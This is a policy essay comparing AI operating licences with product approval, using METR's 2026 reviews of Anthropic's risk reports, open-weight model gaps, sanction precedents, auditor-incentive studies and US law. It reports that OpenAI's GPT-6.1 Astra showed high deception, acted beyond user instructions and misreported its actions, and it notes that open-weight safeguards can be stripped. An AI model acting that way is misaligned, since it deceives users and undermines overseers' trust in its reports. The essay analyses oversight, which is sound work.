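In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, had shown that the model could not do the research.

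METR published three more assessments in October and November, with different levels of access.

| Subject | What METR saw | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models (20 October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | The risk was probably low in July |
| Automated research (5 November) | The private risk report and much other internal data | The risk was low in July, but Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold |
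| Speed of progress (5 November) | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

The October review has the most worrying reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will stop holding as models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but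 did neither.

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

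METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, using a score that combines many benchmarks. In its main analysis, it estimated that recent progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also used evidence from inside the company to reach its overall judgement, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The result applies to tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended work may be slower.

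If the main estimate is right, a safety standard that a regulator revises once a year must remain adequate through almost two years' worth of progress at the old speed.

METR also found a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its private report that it was plausible the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future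 models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. Only someone who had read both the redacted and unredacted versions could have noticed the difference, which is a good argument for letting examiners see private documents. Anthropic wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. That reason is plausible, particularly as faster competitors could be a safety problem, but such redactions also let a company decide how much of the case against it the public can read.

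In mid-October, towards the end of this work, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. The last criticism is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information during the autumn assessment, so METR could not establish that it had seen everything important. A bank cannot lawfully refuse its examiners such requests, and an operating licence would have to give AI examiners a similar right to information.

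### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news, it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

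Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra must have been expensive. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. After releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI said that bad behaviour could block a release. The cancellation is good evidence that it now can, at least when a model behaves clearly worse than the one before it.

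The public can learn little from one blocked release about the releases that went ahead. Suppose OpenAI had considered ten models that year and rejected one. The public would not know whether the other nine had all passed easily or managers had lowered the pass mark for three of them. In its statement, OpenAI also did not say whether its own staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra, which matters a good deal for a model that exceeds its instructions.

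If OpenAI had chosen to release the model, no outside evaluator could have stopped it, just as METR could not have stopped Anthropic. So we have no evidence from either company about what happens when an examiner wants to block a release and the developer refuses.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An examiner enforcing an operating licence would ask for both models' results on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, and for the date OpenAI set the pass marks. If the marks had changed between September and November, the examiner would ask who changed them and why.

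## When would an operating licence fail?

An operating licence assumes that the company still controls its model. Control of this kind let OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A licence fails if the company has given the model away, if the regulator is afraid to suspend the company, if examiners see only what the company chooses to show them, or if the law doesn't apply to the company. Product approval has some of the same weaknesses.

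### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, control their access or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute. Even if a licensed company followed every rule until it published the weights, no licensed operator would control what people did with the model afterwards.

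The best published ("open") models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the release of the first publicly available closed model that matched the leading open models' scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar comparisons. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

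| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall abilities of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall abilities, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, Amazon Ergo, on the same day | 177 days |

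A licence that covered only closed services would therefore delay a dangerous ability from becoming widely available by perhaps three to seven months. Defenders could use that time to fix their software, but they would have to be quick. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The best reply is to require permission before anyone publishes a frontier model's weights. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has described government review before release as one option, possibly combined with opening access to gradually larger groups of users. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that any mandatory risk assessment system should cover open models, because developers who publish weights still have a duty to reduce the risks.

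Reviewers of an open-weight model would have to assume that some users will try to make it dangerous. Testing the model with its filters on would be pointless, since anyone could switch them off. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The reviewers would therefore need to retrain the model themselves to see how dangerous they could make it. Developers rarely supply good evidence at present. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to evaluating open models and reviewed 37 model families. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

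Another option is to put duties on the companies that distribute or run open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove versions modified for harmful purposes. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these sites and the businesses that build on open models are the main places left to check customers and monitor use. The framework also describes ways to mark weights so that investigators can recognise a modified copy.

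Hosts can act on evidence that appears after a model is released, which a pre-release gate cannot do. But if 10,000 people have already downloaded the model, removing it from a website only prevents new downloads from that site. Those people still have their copies and can share them. I would use both measures and rely on the gate for any model that could cause a catastrophe.

Product approval is clearly better suited than an operating licence to models whose weights are published. Those weights stay the same, so test results remain valid, unlike those for a service that changes every week. A licence could provide the same protection by forbidding the holder to publish weights without permission, but that condition would itself be a product approval.

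### Sanctions that a regulator would use

Suspending a large developer's licence could hurt the public more than the violation did. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and many businesses run their own software on one company's models. If a week's suspension would cost customers $1 billion, a sensible regulator would impose it only to prevent a greater expected harm. If suspension were the regulator's only sanction, a developer could commit smaller violations without much fear of punishment.

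The government can meet resistance even when it restricts only some of a company's models. A June order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order damaged the administration's own plan to export American AI, since other countries were already growing frustrated with US technology.

Lesser sanctions would be easier to use:

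| Sanction | What customers lose | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to an earlier version | Recent improvements | OpenAI's voluntary return to an older GPT-4o in 2025 |
| Freeze new releases | Future improvements | Limits on new activities at badly rated banks |
| Cap uses or customers | Access, for some | The limited preview of GPT-5.6, and the Wells Fargo asset cap |
| Appoint a monitor | Nothing directly | The monitor at the bank HSBC from 2013 |
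| Suspend the licence | The whole service | California's suspension of Cruise |

The Wells Fargo case is the strongest precedent for punishing a company that is too important to close. In 2018, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing its total assets beyond their level at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. The bank continued to serve its customers, and the Federal Reserve lifted the cap in 2025. An AI regulator could similarly limit a developer's total computing or its number of business customers.

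The precedent in AI is much less formal. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. When the government doesn't admit to using a sanction, the developer has no finding to correct and no clear way to get it lifted.

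A freeze on new releases looks the most promising to me. Existing customers would keep the service they had, while the developer would lose its lead. By Raschka's measure, a free, downloadable model would catch up with a leading company that released nothing new for 93 days. The freeze would need an exception for urgent repairs. It should also cover internal deployment, because otherwise the company could keep using stronger models to prepare its next release.

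An order to go back to an earlier version would take effect faster, but it would help only if the earlier version lacks the fault. It would not help with poor security or false records. A monitor could deal with those, but one who can only write reports may have little effect on a company willing to ignore them.

A threat to withdraw a product's approval is more credible than a threat to suspend the whole company, since customers can usually move to another of the company's models. The US government showed in June that it would withdraw an approval. A threat to suspend a company is more credible when the company has competitors. For example, California could suspend Cruise more easily because Waymo was still carrying passengers. A regulator could make suspension more credible by requiring large customers to show that they can switch to another developer's model.

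### Auditors whom the company pays

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the most polluting plants had needed an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. The system still worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors had presumably not taken them all.

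The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
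3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and many of the false figures were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, a fall of about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character or skill.

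Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most. They had good reason to worry, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters and sometimes had a plant's electricity cut off. The more honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had ignored them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately, and they warned that the results might not apply to other industries. But they also cite evidence of similar problems in finance. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

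Public officials can be lenient too, although the companies they supervise don't pay them directly. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often, and banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient. They found no evidence that officials were lenient in the hope of a job in banking. Their results suggested instead that state supervisors were more lenient because they gave weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources.

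That result bears on a prediction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of their jobs, and that one who gets equal pay will probably depend on the same investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The prediction is plausible, and the pay gap would make it hard to recruit skilled examiners even if none of them were biased. But the banking study suggests that a regulator should also worry about understaffing and too much sympathy for an important local industry.

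Under the White House accord, each developer appoints its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. A licence could instead use the design tested in Gujarat. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. This would work well for checking change records or the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks.

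Gujarat's audit scheme would be harder to apply to the risk of misaligned models. Cotra found no settled methods of measurement, and without them the regulator would struggle to reward auditors for accuracy. There are also few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Assigning so few at random would achieve little, and each would learn the secrets of several rival developers.

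Examiners might still check paperwork and miss the danger, as the long list of findings at Silicon Valley Bank showed. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring examiners to repeat tests on the live service instead of only reading about them.

Product approval also depends on the company. Drug makers run their own trials, and Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. But a second team can retest a fixed product, while an operating licence needs evidence about the company's habits and decisions, which are easier to hide.

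### Do licences protect the leading companies?

A licence can also benefit the companies it is supposed to control. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes up 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would favour Anthropic because they would require other developers to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, made a stronger charge in July 2026, writing that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). A source close to the administration told Axios that these companies or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source may have had reasons to exaggerate, but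 closed developers do have a commercial motive to seek a ban when a free model is only about three months behind theirs.

A high spending threshold would spare most start-ups this burden, but a company approaching the threshold might still sell itself to a licensed rival to avoid applying. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would help more, because a newcomer would know what the licence required and could go to court if the regulator missed the deadline.

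The present US system has no operating licence, and it also lacks those protections. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the June executive order does not define the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models, or limit how long they keep that advantage. One law firm advised companies to approach federal agencies early to improve their chances of being chosen. Lobbying of this kind favours established companies more than a public test would.

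Product approval would probably be no better for newcomers, who find it harder to survive a long review.

### What American law allows

A US president probably could not create either system without Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found no federal agency with the authority to restrict frontier models in general. The Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance, and AI licensing would almost certainly be such a question. Since another ruling in 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of their powers.

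President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act. Nobody challenged this use of the Act in court before President Trump revoked the order, but Mark and Scher think the Act is a weak basis for a licence because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. The export controls on Fable 5 show that existing law can be applied to particular models, but they restricted foreigners' access and did not give the government standing power to inspect a company.

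Congress could pass a new law, but the agency would still have to write rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major draft. Public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, and the final review can take up to 90 more. If both reviews last the full 90 days, the process takes 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rules. Google would release about 13 to 15 models in that time at its autumn 2026 pace. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps. Delay would harm product approval more than licensing, because a pass mark for models goes out of date faster than a rule about protecting weights or keeping records.

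Free speech is a further obstacle, since US courts distrust laws that require permission to speak. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people create with a model. They doubt that it protects the weights, which are machine instructions and can't be read by a human as an argument. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

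Even if the First Amendment does apply, a licensing system could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and a duty on the government to justify each refusal. Secret criteria like those in the White House framework would be hard to reconcile with the need for clear standards. If a rule targets particular subjects, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a less demanding test to rules that apply regardless of what the speech is about.

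An operating licence seems somewhat safer in this respect than approving each model, because many of its conditions concern conduct, such as who can copy the weights. But a ban on offering any model without a licence would still face the same objection.

### Developers in other countries

The best open models are mostly Chinese, and an American licence would not bind the companies that make them. The voluntary US review doesn't reach them either. It relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

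The government can regulate what happens inside the country. In 2025, the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That resembles an airline licence, which makes the US operator answerable for how it flies a foreign-built aircraft. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. Axios reported in July that officials who opposed heavy regulation stopped both plans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the department had still not listed the developers by mid-October 2026.

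AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the administration was considering a milder rule, which would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure might embarrass a bank into choosing another model, but it would not affect criminals or anyone outside the United States.

A stricter rule would have the same gap. Tom's Hardware reported that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights and run them on their own computers. Users who obeyed the ban would have to switch to American open models that are about three months further behind.

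China's government could do more, since it has power over the developers before they publish. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open models. The draft Beijing proposed in October would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases. Without an agreement between the two governments, each can regulate only its own companies and what happens in its own market.

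Product approval has one practical advantage over an operating licence for foreign open models. American examiners cannot enter a Chinese developer's offices or interview its staff, but they can download its model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They could then tell American hosts not to run a model that failed, though they could not stop its release abroad.
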